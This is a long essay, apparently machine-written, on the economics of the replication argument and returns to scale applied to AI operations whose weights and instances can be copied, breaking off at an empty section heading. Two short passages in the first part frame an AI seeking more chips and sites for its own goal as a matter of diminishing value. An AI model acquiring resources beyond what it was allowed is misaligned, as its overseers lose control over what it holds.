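# The replication argument for constant returns to scale, applied to AI operations that can be copied

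## The replication argument and the parts of an AI operation

According to the replication argument, a producer that doubles every input can at least double its output. If a firm builds an exact copy of a factory and supplies it with the same machines, workers and materials, the copy can produce as much as the original. Economists use the argument to justify assuming constant returns to scale, which means that multiplying all inputs by some number multiplies output by the same number. Much of their work on production and growth relies on this assumption.

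AI seems to suit the replication argument unusually well. No firm can duplicate a skilled workforce exactly, but the owner of an AI model can copy its file and run the copy on a second set of chips. Whether output then doubles depends on what other inputs the original used.

### The second factory

The economist Charles Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, illustrates the replication argument with computer chips. Suppose a manufacturer wants to double its production. It can build a second factory identical to the first, with the same materials and identical workers. It does not have to design the chip again, because the new workers can follow the existing design while the old workers continue to use it. Each factory then makes as many chips as the first made alone. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, repeated the argument with a computer factory and an identical one across the street, and called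 constant returns "a useful benchmark", a modest claim that is probably right.

Miles Kimball (2017), in *There Is No Such Thing as Decreasing Returns to Scale*, credits the argument to Tjalling Koopmans, who explained it in his 1957 book *Three Essays on the State of Economic Science*. Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of economic growth on the fact that the firm has to copy the factory and the workers but not the design. Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, also traced the argument to the premise in physical science that recreating the relevant starting conditions reproduces the same sequence of events.

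The words "at least" are there because a firm with twice as much of everything might find a better arrangement than two copies, as Kimball notes. It has no reason to do worse, since it can simply repeat itself. Kimball also finds the argument useful in practice, because thinking through why a copy might fall short tends to reveal an input that nobody had listed, such as land or managers' time.

### Production functions and returns to scale

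A production function gives the most output obtainable from each combination of inputs. Jones writes one for a new antibiotic as Y = F(A, X), where Y is the number of doses, A is the stock of pharmaceutical knowledge, and X stands for the chemists, rare ingredients and laboratory equipment.

Returns to scale describe how output changes when a producer multiplies every input by the same number. They are constant if doubling all the inputs exactly doubles output, increasing if output more than doubles, and decreasing if it less than doubles. *Returns to Scale*, on the History of Economic Thought (HET) Website, gives an oil pipeline as a pure case of increasing returns. Doubling the steel doubles the pipe's circumference, which quadruples the cross-section that oil flows through. Examples of decreasing returns are harder to find, because a producer who has doubled every input can always double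 output by running two copies of the original operation.

The chip design differs from the other inputs because the manufacturer used it twice without acquiring a second one. Economists call an input nonrival if it can serve any number of uses at once. A rival input, such as a machine or an hour of work, serves only one use at a time. Jones notes that the paper blueprints are rival, so a second factory may have to print its own set, but the information on them is nonrival.

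Romer puts numbers on the distinction. A firm's engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, and with one $10 million factory and 100 workers the firm makes 100,000 drives a year. With two factories and 200 workers it makes 200,000, still from the original 10,000 hours of design. Now suppose the firm had put 20,000 hours into the design and got a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could build. Its two factories would then turn out three times the storage that the single factory did. Returns are constant in the rival inputs alone, and increasing once the design counts as an input too. In symbols, with λ for any number above one:

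F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

Here X must be a complete list of the rival inputs. Romer states this condition explicitly, and it causes most of the difficulty in applying the argument to a real operation.

Skills resemble designs, but Romer counts a person's ability to add as rival, because the person can be in only one place and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A trained AI model is different because its skill is stored in a file that any number of machines can use, though each running copy still needs its own chips.

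### Diminishing returns to one input

If the number of fishing boats in the North Sea doubles, each boat will catch less. The HET Website explains that this is not decreasing returns to scale, though it looks like it, because the sea has not doubled along with the fleet. A fair test of returns to scale would give the second fleet a second North Sea, with its own fish. The sea is a shared input, meaning one that the original and the copy both draw on and that nobody has doubled.

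What the fleet runs into is diminishing returns to one input: the falling gain from adding more of one input while the others stay fixed. A process can have this property and perfectly constant returns to scale at the same time. Take a standard textbook production function, the Cobb-Douglas form, with capital K (machines and buildings) and labor L:

Y = K^0.5 × L^0.5

Output is the square root of capital times the square root of labor. With 100 units of each, output is 10 × 10 = 100.

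| Capital (K) | Labor (L) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | about 141 |
| 300 | 100 | about 173 |
| 400 | 100 | 200 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 |

Doubling capital alone raises output from 100 to about 141. The next hundred units of capital add about 32 and the hundred after that about 27, so a firm that buys only machines has to quadruple them to double its output. Doubling both capital and labor raises output to 200.

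The sum of the two exponents determines the returns to scale for any function of this kind. If they sum to one, returns are constant. The HET Website gives exponents of 0.6 and 0.7 as a case of increasing returns. Doubling both inputs multiplies output by about 2.46, but doubling capital alone multiplies it by only about 1.52, and each further unit of capital adds less than the one before. So if extra chips bring smaller and smaller gains while everything else is held fixed, an AI operation could have decreasing, constant or increasing returns to scale.

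### What an AI operation consists of

An AI operation is everything that produces an AI's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build and run AI systems. Most of the parts below follow its account.

- The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a model behaves. Each one gives the strength of a connection between two units in a large network.
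- The hardware is the specialized chips that do the calculations, with the memory, cables and buildings around them.
- Power runs the chips and the cooling.
- The data pipeline collects, cleans and filters the examples from which a model learns. In a working system it also brings in current information, such as the contents of a database.
- An instance is one running copy of a model, working on its own inputs. Additional software, which developers call scaffolding, connects it to tools such as a web browser or a memory.
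- Managers, who may be people or further instances, divide up the work, hand it out and put the results together.

These parts are used for two different activities, training and serving. Training produces the weights. Its first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and later stages refine the model for particular uses. Serving, also called inference, means running the trained model to do work such as answering a question or repairing a program, and it doesn't change the weights.

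In *Train once, deploy many*, an essay for the research organization Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) estimate that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, while running one instance takes a few dozen. After training a model once, a developer can run as many instances as it has chips for. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that, for a given amount of training, doubling the computing power for serving doubles output, on the intuition that twice as many copies do twice the work.

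That assumption is the replication argument applied to serving, and it also appears in more formal work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models an AI research firm with constant returns to scale and two inputs, computing power for experiments and cognitive labor. The number of AI researchers in the model is the computing power available for serving, adjusted for the quality of the firm's algorithms, divided by the computing power needed to run one copy. Both works assume constant returns in some part of the operation, but neither examines each part to see whether a firm could double it.

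### An invented site with 1,000 chips

Doing so is easier with a specific case. The following operation is invented, and its round numbers describe no real company.

The AI operation has one site with 1,000 chips. The site holds one set of weights and runs 100 worker instances of the model and one managing instance. One data pipeline supplies the material they work on. The workers finish 1,000 tasks a day, or ten each. The tasks are separable, meaning that a worker can do any one of them without knowing how the others turn out. Checking 1,000 unrelated contracts for errors would be one example.

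OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-6.2 models describes a real arrangement of workers under a manager, in which a root agent delegates work to subagents running the same model and then combines their findings. The default is three subagents at a time, which OpenAI also recommends for most work, though it sets no upper limit. It recommends subagents for independent, bounded tasks, and a single agent when each step depends on the one before or when several agents would compete for the same resource.

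Other developers allow many more subagents. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* dates the company's first such system to January 2026 and gives a limit of 300 subagents at once for the version released in April. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes a single main agent directing all of them in the April version. Existing products therefore allow one manager to direct 100 workers, though 300 subagents may not do 300 times the work of one.

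Suppose the owner opens a second site. A full copy of the first has another 1,000 chips with their own power supply, the same weights loaded a second time, 100 more workers, another managing instance and another data pipeline. It also has 1,000 further tasks a day to work on. Without those, the second site would be checking contracts that the first had already checked. If the second site has all of these, the replication argument implies that the two sites together can complete at least 2,000 tasks a day.

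A real owner would be tempted to save money by not doubling every input. The existing manager might direct all 200 workers, or both sites might wait on the same pipeline. The sites might also have to share the available work, if customers want only 1,200 contracts checked a day. The second site then adds fewer than 1,000 tasks because it shares an input with the first. This does not contradict the replication argument, since the owner did not double everything.

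### Why the second site matters

The difference is small at two sites but large at ten. With complete copies, ten sites finish 10,000 tasks a day, and the tenth adds 1,000, as many as the second did. If one input instead stays fixed at its original amount, and output follows the square-root rule of the Cobb-Douglas example with that input in the place of labor, ten sites finish about 3,160 tasks a day, and the tenth adds only about 160. If output grew in proportion to the number of sites, an AI would keep gaining from more chips as long as it could get everything that goes with them. With one input fixed, each new site would be worth less to it than the last, until another was no longer worth acquiring.

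Companies are adding resources on a scale where this matters. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Very little of this is strict replication, because the new chips are often better than the old ones. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Growth figures like these combine added quantity with improved quality, so they cannot by themselves show how much an identical second copy would have added.

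An AI that wants more resources in order to reach a goal may gain little from them, even if doubling its resources exactly doubles its output. If the first 1,000 tasks have already made success nearly certain, another 1,000 can add very little to its chances.

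## What the argument proves, and what exact constancy needs

The replication argument is a proof in four short steps, but it shows only that doubling every input at least doubles output. Under constant returns to scale, output must exactly double, and it must rise by exactly half when every input rises by half. That requires a second assumption, which copying does not support.

### The proof

A production plan is a feasible combination of inputs and outputs. In the plan for the invented AI site, the inputs are everything at the site and a day's supply of tasks, and the output is 1,000 finished tasks. Let x be the full list of inputs and f(x) the most output they can produce.

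1. With inputs x, the original can produce f(x). The list has to include everything the original uses. If the site also depends on an outside database, then x is too short, and a second x will not be enough for a second site.
2. A copy with its own x can produce f(x) as well. This holds if the copy is exact, with equally good chips and equally suitable tasks.
3. The original and the copy can run at the same time, using 2x and producing 2f(x). This is additivity, the assumption that two feasible plans can run side by side without interfering. It would fail if heat from the second site forced the first to slow its chips.
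4. By definition, f(2x) is the most that anyone can get from 2x. Since 2f(x) is one of the amounts they can get, f(2x) ≥ 2f(x).

The last step needs no further assumption about the world, but it limits the result to what a producer could do. A badly run firm may double all its inputs and get less than twice the output. Kimball would attribute that to poor organization or X-inefficiency (getting less output than the inputs allow) rather than to decreasing returns to scale.

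Gérard Debreu (1959), in *Theory of Value*, gave two interpretations of additivity. If the set of feasible plans represents technological knowledge, he thought it clear that two plans which are possible separately are also possible together. If the set describes a whole industry, additivity means that new firms are free to enter. Either way the producer can repeat the step, so that for any whole number k:

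f(kx) ≥ k × f(x)

Knowledge alone may not be enough, though: the crews of two North Sea fleets all know how to fish, but they share one sea.

### Why output may more than double

The proof sets a minimum for output but no maximum. Suppose output is the square of input, so that one plant makes 100 units of output from 10 units of input and 400 from 20. Two separate plants with 10 units of input each would make only 200 in total. Additivity still holds because the producer could run the two small plants, even though one large plant would make more from the same input.

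Lipsey (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Non-Linear Scale Effects*, argues that such options are common. A growing firm often changes its tools and methods, as when a craft workshop becomes a factory with specialized machines. A firm that doubles its labor and capital may exactly double its output if it duplicates its plant, and may less than double it if it builds one larger plant with the same mix of inputs. If it spends the same total on a different mix, it may more than double its output. Scarf (1994), in *The Allocation of Resources in the Presence of Indivisibilities*, attributes much of the advantage of size to indivisibilities, inputs that come only in whole units. A small producer cannot buy a tenth of a machine that would pay for itself only at ten times the output.

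The floor rules out some production functions. Suppose output were the square root of input, so that 4 units of input made 2 units of output and 8 made about 2.83. A producer with 8 units of input could instead run two plants with 4 units each and make 4 units of output. The square root therefore cannot be the true production function if the list of inputs is complete and the plants do not interfere with each other. Oyama (2025), in *6. Production*, a lecture at the University of Tokyo, draws the usual conclusion that decreasing returns reflect the scarcity of some unlisted input.

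For a process like this one, a theorist can always write the missing input in. Call it m, suppose the producer has exactly one unit of it, and let output be

F(x, m) = x^0.5 × m^0.5

This is the earlier Cobb-Douglas function, which has constant returns to scale, and fixing m at one gives the square root of x again. *Chapter 5. Production*, a set of lecture notes that follows the graduate textbook *Microeconomic Theory* by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green, warns against reading much into this. The construction shows that we can interpret production as using a fixed input m, but not that such an input exists, which is one reason critics have called the replication argument a tautology.

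### What exact doubling needs

To get from "at least double" to "exactly double", economists add divisibility: a producer can run any plan at any fraction of its size with the same efficiency. If 2x can produce f(2x), then half of 2x can produce at least half as much, so f(x) ≥ ½ f(2x). Multiplying both sides by two gives

f(2x) ≤ 2f(x)

The replication argument has already shown that f(2x) is at least 2f(x), so the two must be equal.

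Divisibility is a much stronger claim than it looks. A working factory is good evidence that a second one would work, but it is no evidence that a half-size factory would make half as much. The oil pipeline isn't divisible in this way, since a pipe with half the steel carries only about a quarter of the oil. An AI site might not be either, because a model that needs every chip in a group may not run at half speed on half of them.

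Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green's textbook states the general result in terms of the production set, the set of all feasible plans. It calls returns "nonincreasing" if every fraction of a feasible plan is also feasible. A production set is additive and satisfies this condition if and only if it is a convex cone. A convex cone contains every nonnegative multiple of each of its members, including fractional multiples, and every sum of those multiples.

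To illustrate the proof in *Chapter 5. Production*, suppose a producer wants to run a plan at 1.5 times its present size.

- Pick a whole number larger than 1.5, such as 2. By additivity, two full copies of the plan are feasible.
- By the nonincreasing-returns condition, any fraction of those two copies is feasible. Three-quarters of two copies is 1.5 copies.
- To combine this with 0.4 of some other plan, scale that plan in the same way. By additivity, the producer can then run both.

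The same method gives any other multiple, provided there are enough copies to start from. The converse is easier to prove, because a convex cone contains the sum of any two of its plans, which makes it additive, and it contains every fraction of each plan.

A common variant combines additivity with convexity, the assumption that any weighted average of two feasible plans is feasible. If doing nothing is also feasible, so is every fraction of a feasible plan, because each fraction is a weighted average of the plan and doing nothing. Convexity then implies divisibility, so returns are again constant.

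### One and a half plants

Many producers can copy a plant but cannot build half of one. For them, the replication argument applies to whole numbers of plants, such as two or three, but does not establish what happens at scales in between. Economists call this the integer problem.

Running whole plants still limits how far output can fall below exact constant returns. A producer with enough inputs for one and a half plants can run one plant and leave the rest idle, as long as idle inputs do no harm. Its output is then a third less than exact constant returns would give. With inputs for 10.5 plants, the same policy falls short by less than 5%, and with inputs for 100.5 plants, by about 0.5%. The integer problem therefore matters little for a large producer, even if leftover inputs are useless. The size of the steps in output depends on the smallest unit that can work efficiently alone, which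 for an AI model may be a group of chips much smaller than a site.

Leftover inputs are seldom useless. Thayer Watkins points out, in an essay on plant and firm production functions, that a firm chooses how many plants to have and may also choose how much of the year to run them. A firm that wants one and a half plants' worth of output could build two and run one of them for only half the year, at its best rate. In Watkins's model, where labor is the only input, this gives exactly constant returns. Chips are harder to treat this way, because an idle chip still counts in full as an input, and its owner saves little by switching it off unless someone else can rent it in the meantime.

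Watkins also argues that returns are constant when a firm can choose only the number of plants. His proof assumes that if a firm multiplies its labor by some factor, it should multiply its plants by the same factor. But a firm with one plant that multiplies its labor by 1.5 cannot have 1.5 plants, so this version of the proof assumes the integer problem away.

### Jensen's model

Jensen (2013), in *An Endogenously Derived AK-model of Economic Growth*, built a model of how much output a producer loses if it can have only whole plants but can run each one more or less intensively. He compares a plant to a worker. An employer cannot hire half a worker but can hire one part-time, and two people working four hours each may not produce the same as one person working eight.

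In the model, a plant that uses k units of input makes

y = a log(bk)

where log is the natural logarithm and a and b are fixed numbers. With both set to one, output is simply log k. The plant makes nothing until it has more than one unit of input. After that, output per unit of input rises at first, because the plant spreads its initial requirement over more production. It reaches a peak at about 2.72 units (the mathematical constant e), where the plant makes exactly 1 unit of output. Beyond that point output per unit of input falls.

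A producer with K units of input and N plants gets the most output by dividing the input equally, which yields N × log(K/N). If it could choose any N, including fractions, it would always give each plant 2.72 units. Output would then be K/2.72, or about 0.368 per unit of input, at every scale, which is the constant-returns line. If plants must be whole, the producer has to pick the best whole-number N.

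| Total input | Best number of plants | Output | Constant-returns line | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| 4.00 | 1 or 2 | 1.39 | 1.47 | about 6% |
| 5.44 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | none |
| 6.75 | 2 or 3 | 2.43 | 2.48 | about 2% |
| 8.15 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | none |
| 9.48 | 3 or 4 | 3.45 | 3.49 | about 1% |

With 4 units, the producer gets the same result from overworking one plant as from underusing two, so 4 is the worst amount to have between one full plant and two. The worst amount is 6.75 between two and three full plants, and 9.48 between three and four. Even the largest loss is small, and the losses shrink quickly as the number of plants grows.

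In this model, doubling the input can also more than double output. A producer that goes from 4 units of input to 8 could copy what it already does and make 2.77 units of output. But 8 units of input are almost ideal for three plants, which together make 2.94. Doubling the input therefore multiplies output by about 2.12, because the producer is no longer stuck with an awkward size. If it had started from 2.72 units, doubling the input would have exactly doubled its output.

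### When producers choose constant returns

Jensen (2014), in *Replication and Returns to Scale in Production*, asks when producers' own choices would lead to constant returns. He finds that replication alone does not yield the smooth constant-returns function that economists usually assume. Such a function does arise if producers maximize profit and if the efficiency of the underlying process varies with how intensively they run it, with its maximum at a stationary point, where the efficiency curve is level. The result applies even when the number of processes must be a whole number.

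The logarithmic model has a peak of this kind. A plant with 2.5 units of input is 8% below the best size, but its output per unit of input is only about 0.4% lower. A producer with ten plants and half a plant's worth of extra input can give each plant about 5% more, with almost no loss of efficiency. The shortfall in the table therefore falls quickly, roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the number of plants. If spare inputs were left idle, it would fall only in inverse proportion to the number of plants.

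Competition helps keep plants at the best size. In Jensen's 2013 model, perfectly competitive producers pay for capital at the rate that a plant of the best size can just afford, so plants of any other size lose money. The number of plants adjusts until each uses 2.72 units, the best size. This works better in a large economy than in a tiny one, because a total of 4 units, for example, can't be divided into plants of 2.72 each. Where imperfect competition lets producers charge more than their costs, output only approaches the constant-returns line as the number of plants grows.

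Until it gets there, the gain from a little more input is uneven. Just below 4 units, with one plant running, extra input adds output at a rate of 0.25 per unit. Just above 4, the producer opens a second plant and the rate jumps to 0.5. By the tenth plant, the rate stays between 0.35 and 0.39. Suppose a producer buys input in small amounts and stops once the rate falls below 0.3. If it starts with one plant, it stops at about 3.3 units, but if it starts with 7 units, it never stops. Jensen shows that whole economies can diverge in the same way, with one stalling while another that began with slightly more capital keeps growing. A producer that looked further ahead might accept the low returns to reach the next plant.

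Producers can also have reasons to run plants at the wrong size permanently. Jensen considers a tax on each plant, and mentions that setup costs, fixed running costs, regulation that depends on size and limits on credit could have the same effect. With a tax of 1 per plant, a producer waits until it has about 10.9 units of input before it opens a second plant, although four plants would produce the most from that amount. Total output jumps by 1 each time a plant opens, however large the producer becomes.

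Under this tax, doubling the inputs can even yield less than twice the output. By Jensen's formula, a producer with 10.9 units runs two plants and makes 3.39. With 21.8 units it runs three and makes 5.95, about 1.75 times as much. It could double its output by running four plants, but the fourth would cost more in tax than it added. The replication argument still holds, because it is about the largest possible output, which may not be the most profitable one. For the same reason, an AI operation whose owner pays a large fixed cost for each new site could fail to double its output when its inputs double.

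All of these results take b as fixed. If b is a nonrival input that every plant shares, such as a design, then Jensen's constant-returns line becomes a × b × K/2.72. Doubling K still doubles output, but doubling b and K together quadruples it, as in Romer's account of designs. In an AI operation, b could stand for the quality of the weights. Spillovers between plants can also push returns in either direction, as Jensen notes in the 2014 paper. If each new plant makes the others less productive, for example by polluting their water, additivity fails.

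## Whether the argument can be tested

In *There Is No Such Thing as Decreasing Returns to Scale*, Kimball concludes from the replication argument that every apparent case of decreasing returns is better described as a fixed input, poor organization, or waste. He criticizes the U-shaped average cost curve taught in economics courses, in which unit costs fall as a firm grows and then rise again. He thinks the rising part describes a firm that adds other inputs while its top managers stay the same.

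Critics reply that this treats a piece of logic as a claim about firms. Whether a larger firm can do as well as a smaller one depends on how people work together, and economists have no well-tested theory of that. Suppose people in larger groups trust each other less, so a larger firm needs more detailed contracts and spends more on enforcing them. If this happened in every human organization, it would be odd to deny that decreasing returns exist and say that firms merely lack trust.

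A defender can answer that a firm of 100 people could split into ten independent teams of ten. This works if the teams can stay apart. If they have to cooperate, mistrust between teams may do more harm than mistrust within one large group, and only evidence from real organizations can show whether it does.

### The charge of tautology

The replication argument looks like a tautology, a statement that is true whatever the facts are. If a firm seems to have doubled all its inputs but its output does not double, a defender can always name an input that the firm did not double.

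An exchange in the comments on Kimball's essay shows how this can happen. Chris Makler pointed out that a firm with ten openings and 30 applicants hires the ten who suit it best. With 20 openings it must go further down the list, so the second ten will do less. Kimball answered that, after adjusting for quality, the firm has not doubled its labor. He added that this quality may be specific to the firm and invisible in other data. If so, the only sign that the second ten are worse may be that output has not doubled. Economists who can detect an input only in this way could use it to explain any shortfall after the fact, but not to predict one.

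Another commenter called the argument "near tautological", and Kimball agreed. A third took it to its limit by proposing "planets" as the last input. Copying the whole Earth in every detail would surely at least double total output, but no firm could do it.

Kimball's defense, that the search turns up inputs nobody had listed, is good when people can check the suspected input separately. Suppose two AI sites like the invented one together finish 1,700 tasks a day instead of 2,000, and the owner blames the data pipeline they share. The owner can install a second pipeline and count again. If the total rises to 2,000, the pipeline was the missing input, but if it stays at 1,700, the owner has to look for another cause.

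The argument is therefore irrefutable only if its list of inputs is open-ended and includes whatever turns out to matter. If someone writes the list down in advance, the prediction can fail. For example, another 1,000 chips, 100 workers, a manager, a pipeline and 1,000 tasks might not double output. Kimball's blanket denial of decreasing returns relies on the open-ended list, so it doesn't guarantee that buying any particular list of inputs will double an owner's output.

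Carlaw (2020), in *Replication, Uncertainty, Complementarity, and Returns to Scale in the Production of Resilience*, challenges the search for a fixed input more directly. In Carlaw's model, average costs eventually rise without any fixed factor, because of uncertainty and because the components of a capital good depend on each other. This is reason to doubt that a hidden input causes every case of rising costs. It is a weaker objection to the claim that doubling all inputs can at least double output, since the producer could still run two separate units.

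### How economists measure returns to scale

Economists estimate returns to scale from records of what firms use and what they sell. For each input they estimate an output elasticity, which is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more of that input and the same amount of everything else. The elasticities add up to the returns to scale, as the exponents of a Cobb-Douglas function do. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* (2024), a study of Canadian firms, gives average elasticities of 0.59 for intermediate inputs such as materials, 0.33 for labor and 0.04 for capital. The total is 0.96, so a firm that doubled all three would multiply its output by about 1.95.

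A simple comparison of large and small firms would be misleading, because efficient firms tend both to use more inputs and to get more output from them. Many recent studies address this with a two-stage method by Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers. Firms can adjust their purchases of materials quickly, so if they maximize profit and cannot influence prices, researchers can infer the elasticity of output with respect to materials from the share of revenue spent on them. In the second stage, researchers estimate the other elasticities from how the remaining output varies with labor and capital, allowing for each firm's productivity in the previous year.

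Unmeasured inputs are one source of error. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, mentions proprietary software, informal labor and workers' skills as inputs that firm data often miss. Suppose the true elasticities are 0.6 for materials, 0.3 for labor and 0.1 for software that nobody records, so returns are constant. If firms keep the same software as they grow, the estimated elasticities of materials and labor will add up to only 0.9. If software grows in step with the other inputs, those estimates will include its contribution and add up to 1. If software grows faster than the other inputs, the total will exceed 1.

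Prices cause a second problem, because most datasets record a firm's revenue and not its physical output. Suppose a firm with constant returns has to cut its price by about 13% to sell twice as much. When it doubles its inputs, its output doubles but its revenue rises only 1.74-fold. An economist who treated revenue as output would estimate returns to scale of 0.8 instead of 1. If customers always respond to price in this way, the firm's most profitable markup, the excess of its price over the cost of producing one more unit (marginal cost), is 25%. *Using Firm Optimization to Evaluate and Estimate Returns to Scale* argues that, because of such data, firm-level estimates describe how revenue, rather than output, responds to inputs.

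Firms also use their inputs more intensively at some times than others. In a boom, a factory may record 5% more machines and workers and also run each 5% harder. Output then rises by about 10%, which looks like returns to scale of 2. Fernald and Basu, in *Why Is Productivity Procyclical?*, treat varying utilization and increasing returns as competing explanations for why productivity rises in booms, and use an indirect measure of utilization to help separate the two.

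Some methods cannot test constant returns because they assume them. A common shortcut, which Fernald and colleagues describe, sets each input's elasticity equal to its share of total cost, and those shares always add up to one. *Identification and Estimation of Production Function and Consumer Demand Function* (2026) makes the milder assumption that returns are constant over some known range of inputs, which it needs to fix the scale of a production function from revenue data.

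### Estimates for existing firms

In the classic study, *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production*, Basu and Fernald (1997) found approximately constant returns in a typical American industry, with industries defined broadly. Their estimates rose when they combined industries into larger groups, which they attribute to differences between producers. If a boom moves resources to firms that get more out of them, total output grows faster than total inputs, even if no single firm has increasing returns.

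Some of their estimates for individual industries were well below one, which was hard to reconcile with the small profits that firms earned. The conflict follows from an identity. Returns to scale equal average cost divided by marginal cost, and the markup, as a ratio, is price divided by marginal cost. Dividing the first by the second leaves average cost over price, so

returns to scale / markup = 1 − profit share of revenue

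With returns of 0.8 and profits of 3% of revenue, the markup would be about 0.82. Firms would be selling at 18% less than the cost of making one more unit, and they have no reason to do that year after year. In the working-paper version, Basu and Fernald also cite "the possibility of replication" when they discuss the low estimates. That is a sensible use of the argument, but estimates that economists have screened in this way are not independent evidence for it.

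Ahmad, Fernald and Khan, in *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production, Redux*, later found constant or slightly decreasing returns in American industries over 30 years. Using the same identity, they estimated the markup at about 12%.

Newer studies use records of individual firms. McAdam, Meinen and colleagues (2024), in *Returns to Scale: New Evidence from Administrative Firm-Level Data*, cover Belgium, France, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and exclude firms with fewer than ten employees. Kariel and Savagar (2024), in *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity*, study British firms. Shanks (2024), in *Increasing returns to scale and markups*, studies publicly traded American companies using two older methods, Olley-Pakes and Ackerberg-Caves-Frazer.

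| Study | Sample | Method | Returns to scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAdam and colleagues | About 400,000 firms a year, 2008–2018 | Gandhi–Navarro–Rivers | Mean of 0.98 across 373 industries |
| McAdam and colleagues | Same data | Same, allowing for markups | Mean of 1.08 across 219 industries |
| *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* | 620,000 Canadian firms, 2001–2019 | Gandhi–Navarro–Rivers | Mean of 0.96; most firms between 0.92 and 1.00 |
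| Kariel and Savagar | About 50,000 firms a year, 1997–2021 | Gandhi–Navarro–Rivers | Rising over the period |
| Shanks | US listed companies, 1980–2019 | Olley–Pakes; Ackerberg–Caves–Frazer | 1.1 and rising |

The two European results show how much the estimates depend on how prices are treated. When McAdam and colleagues assumed that firms had no power over prices, 32% of industries had returns significantly below one and 10% had returns significantly above one. When they allowed for markups, the figures were 3% and 15%, so most of the apparent decreasing returns disappeared. The comparison is not exact, because the second method gave usable results for only 219 of the 373 industries. Its estimates also vary nearly four times as much between industries, yet fewer differ significantly from one, so the individual estimates must be much less precise.

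In Canada, the largest 5% of firms in an industry had returns to scale about 0.08 higher than firms in the bottom half. According to *Scalable versus Productive Technologies*, 83% of the difference between large and small firms reflects lasting differences in technology. A large firm is therefore a poor guide to what a small firm would produce if it copied itself many times. This pattern may also explain part of the gap between Shanks's estimate and the lower ones, since listed companies tend to be large. Fernald and colleagues note that American company accounts do not report intermediate inputs separately, which may also contribute to the gap.

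The trend over time is also unclear. Kariel and Savagar find rising returns in Britain, but they also cite Ruzic and Ho, who found that returns fell in American manufacturing between 1982 and 2007. The safest reading of all these estimates is that returns are close to constant in a typical industry and vary a good deal around that.

### What an estimate can and cannot settle

A returns-to-scale estimate of 0.96 does not refute the claim that copying at least doubles output. The firms may have left an unrecorded input unchanged or cut their prices to sell more. They may also have expanded badly and produced less than they could have, and the data record only their actual output.

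An estimate of exactly 1 also doesn't show that firms grow by copying themselves. If the firm in the pricing example had increasing returns of 1.25 instead of constant returns, its markup of 25% would cancel them out, and the estimate from revenue would be 1. A firm could also produce an estimate of 1 by building one larger, more efficient plant and losing the gain to poor coordination. Failing to find a significant difference from 1 is even weaker evidence, because an imprecise estimate is compatible with many values.

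### A cleaner test

A better test would copy one operation and count physical output. The owner would list the inputs in advance, supply a second set, and give both operations enough work of equal difficulty. The owner would then count the output of the original alone, the copy alone, and both together.

These counts would distinguish two of the ways the proof can fail. If the original finishes 1,000 tasks alone and the copy finishes only 900, the copy is not exact. If each finishes 1,000 alone but they finish 1,700 together, they are interfering with each other or drawing on a shared input. The owner could then double the suspected input and repeat the third count.

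Firms staffed by humans can hardly run this test, because they cannot hire the same people twice and workers who repeat a task remember how they did it. Makler drew the same contrast in his comment on Kimball's essay, writing that doubling the servers doubles the traffic they can handle, but that hiring humans is "completely different". The owner of an AI model can load identical weights at both sites, check that the files match, and start every instance from the same state. Both sites can then attempt the same tasks in the separate counts, with no memory of an earlier attempt. Instances may still answer the same question differently, so the owner would need to compare averages over many tasks. The owner must also copy the chips, power and supply of work, and using them for software does not make them easier to duplicate.

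A successful test at two sites would not show what happens at ten. If a shared pipeline had enough spare capacity for both sites, output would double even though the owner had overlooked the pipeline as an input. The shortfall would appear only once more sites had used up the spare capacity, so the owner would have to repeat the test at every size that mattered.

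## Copying the system that does the work: weights, chips and instances

To open the second site, the owner of the 1,000-chip operation copies the weight file, loads it onto 1,000 new chips, starts 100 more workers and sends them tasks. Copying the file costs almost nothing. The other steps use memory, chip time and network capacity, which the owner must buy again or share between the sites.

### Copying and loading the weights

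DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores each weight in one byte, so the file takes up about 671 gigabytes. The second site needs that much disk space and a connection to copy the file, but it doesn't need a second training run.

The chips cannot use the file until it is in their own memory. Zuo and colleagues estimate that loading it from ordinary cloud storage takes a little over five minutes. If eight groups of chips load it over the same link at once, each waits about 43 minutes because they share the link's capacity. Huawei's system shortens the wait by reading the file once into a pool of memory that all eight groups can access. All eight can then start after about five minutes, and any group that needs the model again can load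 it from the pool in about five seconds. One copy in the pool is as useful to the eight groups as eight copies would be, because the information in the weights is nonrival.

The loaded copies are rival, however, like the printed blueprints in Jones's chip example, though far more expensive. DeepSeek-R1's weights alone would fill more than eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model takes additional memory. In Jones's production function, the information in the weights belongs in A, and the chips and memory that hold each copy belong in X.

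A second identical weight file therefore adds nothing to output if it stays on a disk. Loading it into the first site's chips would reduce output by taking up memory that the workers need. With 1,000 new chips to run the file, the owner can finish another 1,000 separable tasks a day. Only a different file, with better weights from a larger training run, could raise the output of the old chips.

### Starting the workers and sending them tasks

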